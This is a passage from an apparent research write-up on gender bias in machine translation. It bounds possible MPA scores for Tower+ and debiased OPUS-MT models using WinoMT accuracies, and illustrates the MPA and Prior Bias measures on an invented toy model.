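Nobody has published an MPA score for Tower+, but its accuracy on the two halves of WinoMT limits what the score could be, as accuracy did for the contrastively trained SMaLL-100. The score must be at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the lower of the two accuracies.

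| Possible MPA (%) | Debiased OPUS-MT | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21–53 | 75–87 |
| French | 13–48 | 51–75 |
| Ukrainian | 0–34 | 17–58 |
| Russian | 0–33 | 4–51 |

In Spanish and French the ranges do not overlap, so Tower+ must follow the pronoun more often than the debiased OPUS-MT models. In Ukrainian and Russian, its higher accuracy is not enough to show whether it does.

Tower+'s small stereotype gap is consistent with the finding that scale alone brings no general advantage, because Tower+ had instruction tuning and preference training as well as more parameters, and it started from a newer model with better multilingual abilities than Llama 2. Given the TowerInstruct result, instruction tuning probably contributed. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TowerInstruct kept a 26-point gap while Tower+ has almost none, although Tower+ was tested on other languages.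 Testing Gemma 2 9B and the model after each stage of Rei and colleagues' training would show where the gap disappeared.

### The two measures on a debiased model

MPA and Prior Bias would help most where accuracy stays level. Applied to the invented model from the earlier log-odds illustration, with an even split counted as half masculine, they give these results:

| Change to the model | Correct genders | Correct pairs | Masculine with "they" (%) |
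|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 83 |
| No default | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 50 |
| No stereotypes | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 100 |
| Stronger cue | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 83 |

Only Prior Bias shows that the default is gone. The number of correct pairs here rises only with a stronger cue, which doesn't change Prior Bias. The 50% in the second row doesn't show the stereotypes that remain, so researchers would need to report Prior Bias separately for each group of jobs.

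Hard debiasing changed the accuracy of the OPUS-MT models too little to show whether it affected their use of the pronoun. In Spanish, the published scores are consistent with an MPA between 20% and 52% before the edit and between 21% and 53% after it. The exact figures could be computed from the translations that Staliūnaitė and colleagues already scored, which include both halves of WinoMT. Measuring Prior Bias would require running both the original and edited models on the neutral sentences, which Manna and colleagues have released.

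No published study appears to have applied either measure to a debiased encoder-decoder model. The closest work is by Lee and colleagues, who found that contrastive training shifted the gender of the second person in WinoMT sentences towards that of the pronoun. A sentence with "they" would show whether the default itself had changed, because it has no gendered pronoun that could influence the wrong person's gender.
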